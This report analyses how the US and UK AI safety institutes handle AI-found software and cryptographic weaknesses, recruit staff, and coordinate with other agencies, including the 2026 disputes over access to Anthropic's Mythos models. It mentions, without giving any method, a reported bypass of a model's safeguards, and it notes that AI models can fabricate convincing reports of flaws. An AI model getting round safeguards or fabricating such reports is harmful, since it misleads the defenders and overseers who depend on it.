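The US institute has so far worked on guidance. NIST lists a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on workshops and a literature review. It also lists a later set of practices for responding to incidents while developers are still training or testing a model. Such guidance can help companies notice and record the same things, which would make any reports they send easier to compare.

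### From a software flaw to a patch

AI models also find weaknesses in software, often faster than anyone can repair them. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for companies, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The government announced the launch of the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline (K&L Gates, 2026).

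The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, with contributions from CISA and the defence department. Banks are among the organisations with most to lose, which may explain why the Treasury runs a technical service. The order does not mention the US institute in connection with the clearinghouse.

The White House set out the clearinghouse's tasks in the order. Put in sequence, they suggest the following route for a flaw:

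1. A company, researcher or agency scans a piece of software with an AI model. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, so that ten organisations don't all search the same program while nobody checks another.
2. The finder reports a suspected flaw. Gold Eagle has a reporting platform for this, which officials developed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. Specialists check that the flaw is real. AI models can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.
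4. The clearinghouse decides which flaws are most urgent, for example because hospitals or power companies rely on the software.
5. The people who maintain the software write a patch, and the clearinghouse helps to distribute it.
6. Each organisation installs the patch on its own computers.

Steps five and six are likely to be the slowest. Small groups of volunteers maintain many open-source programs (software whose code anyone may read and reuse), and a model that finds a hundred flaws overnight can give them months of work. Many companies don't know which open-source programs their products contain. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that after hackers exploited the Log4j logging tool in 2021, CISA and its partners spent months finding and fixing the affected software.

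At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find more, and described the scale of discovery as a "step function change". The announcement does not include the number of reports or patches, or the time a repair takes. Repair time would be the most informative of these, because a clearinghouse that collects flaws faster than others can fix them builds up a list of unfixed flaws that hostile intelligence services would want to steal.

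The NSA, one of the agencies consulted, protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and it can use unpatched flaws to do so. The order contains no rule against exploiting a reported flaw before the patch is ready, so a company that worries about this may prefer to report flaws directly to the software's maintainers.

### The cryptography warnings of autumn 2026

A patch can fix a mistake in a program, but not a weakness in the mathematics the program relies on. Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. Cryptographers have long expected a large quantum computer to solve these problems eventually, so NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Organisations had planned to move to it over several years.

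AI companies had already published some work on attacking ciphers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other targeted a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies reported other findings privately to the government.

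VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US institute that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer.

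The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had yet confirmed or denied the request, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA objected to the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. That statement might be compatible with a narrow request about code-breaking, so it remains unclear exactly what the agency asked for.

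The public had its first official warning on 2 December. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In separate guidance, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods and to remove several kinds of encryption, some of them common on ordinary websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

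Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

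They also restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and began strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not mention a pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

None of the official statements named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that this left security engineers to piece the story together from hints. Filippo Valsorda, a respected cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack that works on widely used elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush a difficult upgrade and break things. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, a question nobody can answer without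 access to the agency's secrets. But publishing the details before banks and hospitals had changed their systems would have helped attackers too, and the government told people what to do without revealing how the attack works.

The US institute's role is poorly documented. VandeHei, a journalist, names it as one of two bodies that the companies told. The institute did not sign the statement of 2 December, and the companies' statement refers only to "the US government". NIST (2026), its parent agency, issued a short statement on 3 December under its post-quantum programme, expressing confidence in the new standards and urging a faster move to them. The NIST statement does not mention the institute, and Soghoian points out that it doesn't appear to address the private findings. There is no public record of the UK institute's involvement either.

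The institutes' published tests would probably not have caught the problem. ExploitBench and The Last Ones measure attacks on software and networks, and neither tests whether a model can find a new weakness in the mathematics of encryption. The government learned of the problem because two American companies looked for such weaknesses themselves and chose to report what they found. A foreign laboratory that made the same discovery would have had no reason to report it to the NSA.

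## How does an institute recruit and keep technical staff?

An AI safety institute has to compete with the NSA and AI companies for the few people who can judge whether an AI model has found a real weakness in encryption. It pays much less than the companies do, and it also needs biologists, statisticians and people who can negotiate with a developer's lawyers.

### Six teams and their skills

The US institute divides its work among six small teams. The table combines the descriptions on CAISI's careers page with the skills NIST requested in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025).

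| Team | Main work | People it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Tests whether outsiders can hijack AI agents or corrupt their training data | Machine learning engineers, red-teamers |
| Applied Systems | Studies AI in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks measure what they should | Measurement scientists, statisticians |
| Chem/Bio | Tests models that predict or design molecules | Computational and structural biologists, chemists, biosecurity experts |
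| Cyber | Tests how well models find software flaws and exploit them | Hackers, vulnerability researchers |
| Frontier Assessment | Tests American and foreign models, builds software for large test runs, briefs officials | Software engineers, AI researchers who write clearly |
| Partnerships | Manages agreements with companies and universities, develops guidelines and voluntary standards | Policy and standards specialists |

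Measurement scientists are easy to overlook when hiring. A hacker can set up a simulated network for models to attack, but an institute also needs measurement scientists to work out how much of the difference between two models' scores is due to chance.

None of the six teams specialises in intelligence on hostile groups, so the institute gets this intelligence from other agencies. It still needs a few people with security clearances to handle it.

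In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests 34 new posts for the institute, including 14 for AI scientists and research engineers and two for "senior cyber offense specialists". NIST cites chemical and biological threats among its reasons for the request, but no job title mentions biology, and the two "physical scientists" may or may not be chemists. Even with all 34 posts, the institute would still need biologists from other agencies.

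### Budgets and pay

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American one has about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST puts the American figure at $11 million.

The American institute's headcount is harder to establish. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes the institute, had funding for the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in 2026. The budget request implies that each new employee would cost about $203,000 a year in salary and benefits. At that rate, the institute's $11 million would pay for 54 people and leave nothing for computers, so it probably employs considerably fewer.

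The request would raise the institute's budget to $27 million, or $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Pay and benefits make up slightly less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services. In return, NIST promises to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four.

The budgeted salary is $143,913 for 21 of the new posts, $169,279 for ten, and $77,771 for the other three, which are in administrative and technical support. In 2025, the leading AI companies commonly advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. The UK institute advertised technical jobs that year at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for scarce skills. The top of that range was worth roughly $190,000, so the UK institute could pay its most senior specialists more than the American one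 plans to.

Neither institute can match the companies, so they have to attract people in other ways. An engineer at an institute might examine unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, while an engineer at OpenAI doesn't normally get to examine Anthropic's. The UK institute can also offer priority access to public supercomputers and a direct line to the prime minister's office. These advantages have attracted some senior people. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team.

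Both institutes describe themselves as startups within government. Like employees at a startup, the American institute's staff can't be sure how much funding it will have next year.

### Ways to bring people in

An institute can hire staff, borrow them or pay someone else to do the work. The table roughly compares these options, but individual cases vary a lot.

| Route | Speed | Cost to the institute | Access to secrets | Risk of a conflict of interest |
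|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Months | Ordinary government pay | Full, once cleared | Moderate; recruits may own shares in a former employer |
| Special hiring power | Faster, as normal appointment rules don't apply | Higher pay | Full, once cleared | Higher, as the best candidates often come from AI companies |
| Fixed-term post | Months, unless a central scheme finds the candidates | Ordinary or higher pay | The wait for a clearance can use up much of the term | High; the employee will soon need another job |
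| Secondment from an agency | Weeks, if the agency agrees | Low if the agency keeps paying | Often immediate | Low as regards companies, but the person may favour the home agency |
| Secondment from a university | Months | An academic salary | None at first | Depends on who funds the person's research |
| Fellowship | Fixed application rounds | Low, and an outside body may pay | Usually none | Depends on who pays the fellow |
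| Contract with an outside evaluator | Slow to agree, but then provides a whole team | Varies widely | Only if the contractor has cleared staff and premises | High if the contractor also works for developers |

*15 U.S.C. § 275*, reproduced by FindLaw, lets the commerce secretary appoint scientists and engineers to NIST as "critical technical experts" outside the usual hiring rules and pay them up to roughly the vice president's salary. That is well above the $169,279 in the budget request. But the limit is 15 people for all of NIST, which also has to recruit quantum physicists and chip engineers. The power expires on 9 August 2027, though a Senate bill would extend it to 2035 and double the limit.

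The Department of Energy has a larger version of this hiring authority. Its under secretary for science can appoint up to 60 technical staff without regard to the civil service laws, according to CustomsMobile's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*. They can serve for up to three years, and the department can dismiss them at any time if its research needs change (govinfo). The department could use this authority to hire an expert whom the institute can't afford and have that person join joint tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

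The newest route is the US Tech Force, which Trump announced in December 2025 to bring engineers into federal agencies, usually for two years. *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'* (Johnivan, 2025) lists the Treasury and the defence department among the agencies the Tech Force will support. Both later became lead departments for the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. In the same order, the White House told the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, to expand the Tech Force's route for cybersecurity specialists. The deadline was 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

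The Tech Force will probably do more for those departments than for the institute. The order's instruction to expand it appears in the section on defending government networks, so the recruits may spend their time protecting agencies from hackers rather than testing models. The scheme also doesn't help the institute find biologists. OPM's list of the bodies that help lead it includes the White House science office and the National Science Foundation, but not NIST.

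Fellowships suit researchers who want to try government work without leaving academia for good. The Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme. Its application rounds are in February and August, so a statistician who hears about it in September has to wait until February to apply.

An institute can use outside evaluators to get expertise without employing anyone. Scale, for example, found the chemists for DualChem. However, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. This doesn't mean that Scale's results are biased, but an institute that relies on such a contractor should repeat some of the tests itself.

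### From advertisement to clearance

If the US institute had advertised for a hacking specialist on 5 January 2026, the specialist could have started work around 15 April and received a top secret clearance around 11 December. Federal agencies aim to fill a post in about 80 days, but the average has been nearer 100. The institute would have applied for the clearance after the specialist started. The average wait for one in 2025 was roughly eight months, according to official figures that leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

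| Stage | Length | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | – | 5 January 2026 |
| Selection, offer and first day at work | 100 days | 15 April 2026 |
| Top secret clearance | 240 days | 11 December 2026 |

The whole process, from advertisement to clearance, takes 340 days, or about 11 months. The UK institute estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have grown about fivefold in that time. The US institute might by then have wanted someone with different skills. This specialist would also have had no access to the NSA's classified benchmark while the agencies were building it.

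The institute can give new staff useful work while they wait for clearance, because most of its tests are unclassified. An agency whose work is mainly secret may have to keep people waiting at home. In September 2026 the US cyber agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*), and some of them presumably had other offers.

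Waiting for a clearance uses up a larger share of a short contract. An engineer on a two-year term who waits eight months loses a third of the time available for secret work. An institute can save some time by starting the clearance application as soon as a candidate accepts the job. It can also look for people who already have a clearance, since one agency will usually accept another's. Former NSA staff and laboratory scientists are therefore attractive recruits even if they know little about AI, because they may learn enough about it in less time than an AI engineer would wait for a clearance.

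### The citizenship rule

The US institute employs only American citizens, even for posts where all the work is unclassified, such as checking the statistics in published benchmarks. This excludes the many foreign nationals who do research at American AI companies and universities. The rule makes sense for secret work, since a foreigner can rarely get a US clearance.

Staff also have to work in person, in Washington or San Francisco, although the institute may make exceptions for people who aren't employees. Because engineers can change jobs without moving house, the San Francisco office makes it easier for the institute to recruit from the companies, and presumably for the companies to recruit from the institute.

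The UK is less restrictive. Its civil service can employ Irish and most Commonwealth citizens in many posts, but reserves some sensitive jobs for British nationals. An institute could copy this division by keeping its secret work for citizens and opening the rest to anyone it trusts. It would then have to manage two groups of staff who can't discuss everything with each other, but it already does this while new staff wait for clearance.

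### Losses in the United States

The institute was barely a year old when the Trump administration began to cut the federal workforce. In February 2025 Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. These employees are still in their trial period and are the easiest to dismiss. A long-established laboratory has relatively few of them, but a new institute has hired nearly everyone recently, which is why Axios described the institute as "gutted".

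NIST shed more than 700 posts in the first year or so of Trump's term, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. The institute reports directly to NIST's director, so these weren't its own staff. But the laboratory handles NIST's work on encryption standards, which became urgent in the autumn of 2026, and employs many of the measurement experts the institute might have consulted.

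The institute's leadership has been even less stable:

- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025.
- Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and was out within a week.
- Chris Fall succeeded him and resigned in July after three months.
- Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. He was still doing both jobs in November.

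Fall had run the energy department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Syzov, 2026, *Trump's new AI "tsar" has already resigned*, in Ukrainian). That office oversees many of the national laboratories, so he would have known whom to contact at them. He gave no public reason for resigning.

In December 2025 the institute was inviting engineers, biologists and anyone else with "a passion for AI" to get in touch. By 30 September 2026, the last day of the government's financial year, its careers page listed all six teams as not hiring. In June, Congress was still working on the budget that would pay for the 34 new posts, so the institute may have been waiting for the money. But it had also lost staff, and ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research, which probably hurt morale. Scientists build their careers on published work, so an institute that offers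 neither publications nor high pay will struggle to recruit them.

The British institute has also changed directors, but it has kept its budget and its technical team. Irving and Summerfield ran the science throughout, so a new recruit could be fairly sure who would supervise the work. American recruits have had less reason for confidence. The hacking specialist in the example would have seen the director leave and the institute change its name before the clearance came through.

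### Conflicts of interest

Most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. An institute that refuses to hire them will miss things they would have noticed, but hiring them risks conflicts of interest, because they may own shares in those companies, have friends there or want to work there next.

The simplest problem is that recruits may own shares in the companies whose models they would test. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so an engineer with shares in OpenAI must either sell them or stay away from OpenAI's models. Selling can be difficult if the company isn't publicly traded, and a small team can't easily spare people. If two of a team's four hackers came from Anthropic and still held shares in it, neither could help test a new Anthropic model.

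Future jobs are harder to regulate, because staff do not have to declare where they hope to work next. A tester who hopes to join a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the US institute. Nothing suggests that this affected her decisions there, but the institute's first agreements with developers, in August 2024, included one with Anthropic. A waiting period before staff can join a company whose models they tested would reduce such doubts. It would also put off some good candidates, because they would have to accept a restriction on their next job as well as lower pay.

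Burns' removal shows the opposite danger. Syzov, citing The Washington Post, writes that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was then in a dispute. If so, the administration was more concerned that he came from a company out of favour than that he would be too lenient with Anthropic's models. His removal may discourage others at Anthropic from taking government jobs. The UK institute, by contrast, had a former OpenAI manager as its technology chief until that September.

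Matt Clifford, who helped organise the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, was chair of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, when he took a job at Anthropic. He gave up the chair in September 2026. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards for managing the conflict had lasted five days, and that MPs wanted to know how anyone had approved the arrangement. Conflicts of interest are much easier to manage when an official has left a company than when they still work there. The same arrangement would have been worse at the UK institute, which, unlike ARIA, tests models for the government.

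Fellows and contractors can escape the rules for employees altogether. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, tries to deal with this. Before starting AI work under the bill, a fellow, consultant or contractor would have to certify, together with the head of the agency, that they would not perform tasks reserved for government officials. Each agency's inspector general would also audit each year how many such people the agency used, what they did and who paid them. The information about who paid them would be the most useful to publish, because if a foundation with money from an AI company pays a fellow's salary, the public should know that before reading the fellow's evaluation of that company's model.

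### Does an institute drain its partners?

If a defence laboratory has four nerve agent specialists and lends one for a year, it loses a quarter of its capacity in that field and can't advertise for a replacement with the same experience.

In June 2026, CISA's head of infrastructure security moved to the White House cyber office, which set off a series of internal reassignments, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA had already been through a year of staff cuts. It has to rebuild its own teams while serving on the TRAINS Taskforce and helping run the hacking tests under Order 14409, so it is a poor source of spare experts for an AI safety institute.

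Borrowed staff can also leave quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shrank in June 2026, the intelligence officers on loan to it were believed to have returned to their home agencies. That office coordinates the whole intelligence community, so a small civilian institute would have even less chance of keeping a secondee whom the NSA wanted back.

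No government has published figures on how many people its AI safety institute takes from other agencies. An institute is tiny compared with the NSA or GCHQ, so borrowing a few people does them little harm. The risk is greater in narrow fields such as nerve agents or reactor control systems, where a country may have only a handful of experts. An institute would do better to borrow these people for two weeks around a particular test than for a year, and to pay their laboratory for the time. Secondments also benefit the lender if the person returns, because a weapons chemist who has spent some months testing frontier models can teach colleagues what the models get right. If the chemist leaves for an AI company at three times the salary, both the laboratory and the institute lose that expertise.

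## What makes work between agencies succeed or fail?

Agencies that lend each other specialists also have to agree on who leads, who pays and what they are trying to achieve. AI safety institutes have only a short record of doing this, but auditors and official inquiries have examined other kinds of joint government work for decades.

### What federal auditors look for

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) recommends eight practices for agencies that work together and illustrates each with an earlier audit.

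| Practice | What GAO asks | What an audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Do the members agree on the problem and on the results they want? | Agencies promoting substitutes for radioactive materials had no shared goals or measures, which left the country more exposed to a dirty bomb |
| Ensure accountability | Does anyone track progress, and do staff get credit for joint work? | The agriculture department made the takeover of an animal disease laboratory part of its leaders' performance standards, and the transfer stayed on track |
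| Bridge organisational cultures | Do the members trust one another and use words in the same way? | Nuclear clean-up sites each had their own idea of what "research and development" meant, so the energy department could not rely on its records |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Who leads, and what happens when that person goes? | The early Covid-19 vaccine roll-out fell short of expectations, and GAO called for clearer federal leadership |
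| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who does what, and how does the group decide? | Three departments implementing an employment law set up a clear chain from political leaders to nine working groups |
| Include relevant participants | Are the right bodies present, with people who can commit them? | The State Department planned a new cyber bureau without telling six agencies that worked with it on the subject |
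| Leverage resources and information | Who supplies staff and money, and can members see each other's data? | Agencies with a joint food security strategy could not easily see what the others planned to spend |
| Develop and update written agreements | Is the arrangement on paper, and does anyone revise it? | The State and Commerce departments had a sound general agreement, but no method for updating the instructions for one joint programme |

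GAO based the list on academic research, its own past reports, and interviews with nine specialists and six senior officials who had led joint work. It did not compare groups that followed the practices with similar groups that didn't. The list is therefore a good guide to what commonly goes wrong, but not proof that a group that follows it will succeed.

A single leader can decide faster and is easier to hold responsible, but shared leadership gives more agencies a reason to support the work. Executive Order 14409 combines both approaches by having three departments share the work on the hacking benchmark while one official sets the threshold.

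GAO can't force anyone to take its advice. In 2020 it recommended that the health department set a date for a national vaccine plan, and it repeated the recommendation in January 2021. It closed the recommendation in April 2022 because most of the vaccination had already happened. GAO also blamed poor leadership at the health department for hindering the response to the 2022 mpox outbreak and other emergencies, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025). Adding a health agency to an AI taskforce would bring in missing knowledge, but someone else might have to coordinate the work.

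GAO mentions several forms of joint work, including task forces, coordinators whom the president appoints, and agencies that share a building. TRAINS is a task force. For counterterrorism, Britain and the US both chose to put people from different agencies in the same building.

### Two counterterrorism centres

Secondment can fail when seconded staff need the host agency's permission to pass on what they learn. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI had agents on loan to the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden. In January 2000, one of them drafted a message to tell the FBI that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the CIA had held the message back, and al-Mihdhar became one of the hijackers.

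Britain opened its Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) at MI5's headquarters in June 2003. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, the police, the armed forces and several ministries. The US National Counterterrorism Center followed in 2004, and many of its staff are also on loan from other agencies.

Analysts on loan bring their contacts with them and make new ones by sharing a building. A police officer can skip the formal request and ask a signals intelligence analyst how reliable a report is, and both have clearance to discuss the answer.

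JTAC's best-known product is the threat level for international terrorism, a single word such as "substantial" or "severe". Its analysts settle their disagreements before they issue the level, so police forces and airports get one answer. An AI institute and its partners could likewise agree on a joint assessment of each new model before issuing it.

A joint assessment can still be wrong, because it can only draw on what the agencies know. The UK's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) lowered the threat level in late May 2005, and on 7 July four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. None of the agencies had known about the plot. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2006 that the decision to lower the level had been reasonable on the intelligence available, and that a higher level would probably not have prevented the attacks.

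In 2009 the American centre did have access to much of the information it needed. A Nigerian banker had warned the US embassy in Abuja that his son might have joined extremists in Yemen, and intelligence agencies had separate reports of a plot there involving a Nigerian. On 25 December the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner on its way to Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode properly. The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 failures across several agencies. Analysts lacked tools to search all the relevant databases together, and a White House review found that nobody had clear responsibility for following up leads like this one. The centre then created teams to follow them up.

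The American centre also has limited authority. Its director can plan counterterrorism work across the government but by law cannot order operations. The head of the US AI institute, who works several levels below the commerce secretary, has even less power over the NSA or a weapons laboratory.

Agencies are often reluctant to lend good people. The US intelligence agencies eventually made time spent working in another part of the intelligence community a normal requirement for promotion to senior posts. This gave ambitious officers a reason to accept a temporary posting, and it is the kind of reward GAO means when it discusses accountability.

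### How agencies gained and lost access to Mythos

In 2026 several US agencies wanted to use Anthropic's AI models while other parts of the government were trying to restrict them.

The dispute began over contract terms. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February it refused to drop these limits. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

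President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge blocked that order and parts of the supply chain designation later in March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave about 40 organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Axios reported that the NSA was one of them, even though it belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. The US institute was reportedly testing the model too. But CISA, which helps banks and power companies defend themselves, did not have access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether this had slowed its efforts to get access. Anthropic chose who received the model,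 so the government was not solely responsible for CISA's lack of access.

Civilian agencies were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model in early June. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) cites five anonymous people familiar with the matter. It reports that many agency technology chiefs complained that the national cyber director's office had told them too little about how to obtain and use Mythos. One source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. In the absence of official guidance, Anthropic had briefed the technology chiefs itself in May. Another source said that the frustration was not uniform and that the cyber director's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. Agencies that obtained the model would still have to check and repair any flaws it found.

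CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, two months after the launch, but still had no clear White House guidance on using it, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer models: Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to vetted organisations, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, while Anthropic disputed how significant it was. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Axios reported that Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying.

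Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* attributes this to the export controls, so the defence department's supply chain label was not the direct cause. The NSA may still have had access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. Its red teams had reportedly been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's internal networks.

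Commerce began to relax the controls two weeks later. On 26 June it restored Mythos 5 to a list of about 100 approved organisations, though the commerce secretary reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. Nextgov/FCW does not say whether the NSA was on the list or when its analysts regained access. By 7 July CISA was reportedly using Mythos to look for flaws in government code (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, 2026).

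The export dispute had ended after 18 days, but the supply chain dispute continued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one supply chain risk designation on 27 August as retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, and the government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

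Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Which practices were missing

The agencies were not working toward a common outcome. The Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems while the NSA, part of the same department, was using Mythos. The Treasury and the national cyber director were negotiating wider civilian access, and Commerce then imposed controls that led Anthropic to cut off access for everyone. Each aim was defensible, but together they left the agencies working at cross purposes, which GAO warns about.

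Roles were unclear as well. If Defense One's sources are right, the cyber director's office largely prevented technology chiefs from deciding which models to use, but did not decide for them. Written guidance would have helped even if it had ruled the models out, since agencies could then have spent the time on other defences. The office's leadership was also unsettled, with several senior officials, including its head of policy, planning to leave.

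It is harder to judge whether Commerce consulted the right people. The ban on access for foreign nationals was not aimed at NSA staff, who are American citizens. But if Commerce had asked the NSA or Anthropic how the company would comply, it might have learned that a complete shutdown was likely. The US institute, also part of Commerce, could have checked Amazon's finding. Press accounts do not establish whether Commerce took either step.

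GAO's practices would not have settled the argument over military use, which was a real disagreement between a company and the president. But the government could have agreed in advance that testers and network defenders would keep their access during a dispute with a supplier. Memorandum 11, issued a week before the export controls, let agencies make exceptions for testing when they stop buying from a company. It did not cover cases where another department's order led the supplier to withdraw the product.

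Britain handled access to Mythos Preview differently. In April, the NSA's British counterparts said they had the model through the UK institute, according to Axios. The institute dealt with the developer on their behalf, so each agency didn't have to negotiate separately. But if the institute loses access, as it briefly did in September 2026, the agencies may lose theirs too.

### TRAINS and the UK arrangement

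The table applies GAO's practices to the TRAINS Taskforce and to the UK institute's work with its partners. "Met" means public evidence shows at least the core of the practice, and "not met" requires evidence that it was missing. Everything else counts as "not publicly known", because agencies may keep some arrangements secret. Two practices are split into two rows each because the evidence differs between their halves.

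| Practice | TRAINS | UK arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Common outcomes: a shared problem | Met: NIST lists the risks and the joint tasks | Met: ministers named the risks |
| Common outcomes: defined results | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Accountability | Not publicly known: no figures for joint tests | Not publicly known: the institute reports on its tests, but not on how its partnerships perform |
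| Organisational cultures | Not publicly known | Met: exercises and briefings with security bodies in 2025 |
| Leadership: a named lead | Met: the US institute chairs | Met for criminal misuse, where the team is based in the institute; otherwise not publicly known |
| Leadership: continuity | Not met: the institute had three heads between April and July 2026 | Not met at the top in 2026, though the senior scientists stayed |
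| Roles and responsibilities | Not publicly known since June 2026, when Trump revoked the memorandum that assigned tests to agencies | Not publicly known: ministers named partners but not who decides |
| Relevant participants | Not publicly known: no outbreak agency among the founders, and later members unnamed | Not publicly known: no health body named, but "national security community" could include one |
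| Resources and information | Not publicly known: members lend staff and facilities, but in unknown amounts | Met for the institute's own budget; partners' contributions not publicly known |
| Written agreements | Not publicly known: any agreement among the members is unpublished | Not publicly known: any agreements with the security agencies are unpublished |

The leadership changes matter more for TRAINS because so little else about it is public. GAO found that written agreements are particularly useful when leaders change, since a new head can see what the members promised. If TRAINS has a charter setting out who does what, it could have kept working fairly well through 2026, but if it relied on personal understandings with the previous director, the members may have had to start again twice in four months.

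Governments could easily fill some of the gaps in the table without revealing secrets. JTAC and the National Counterterrorism Center handle highly classified intelligence, yet their governments have published what each centre is for, whom its head answers to and where many of its staff come from. NIST could name the newer members of TRAINS and the agency that leads on each risk, and the UK government could name any health body that advises its institute on outbreaks.

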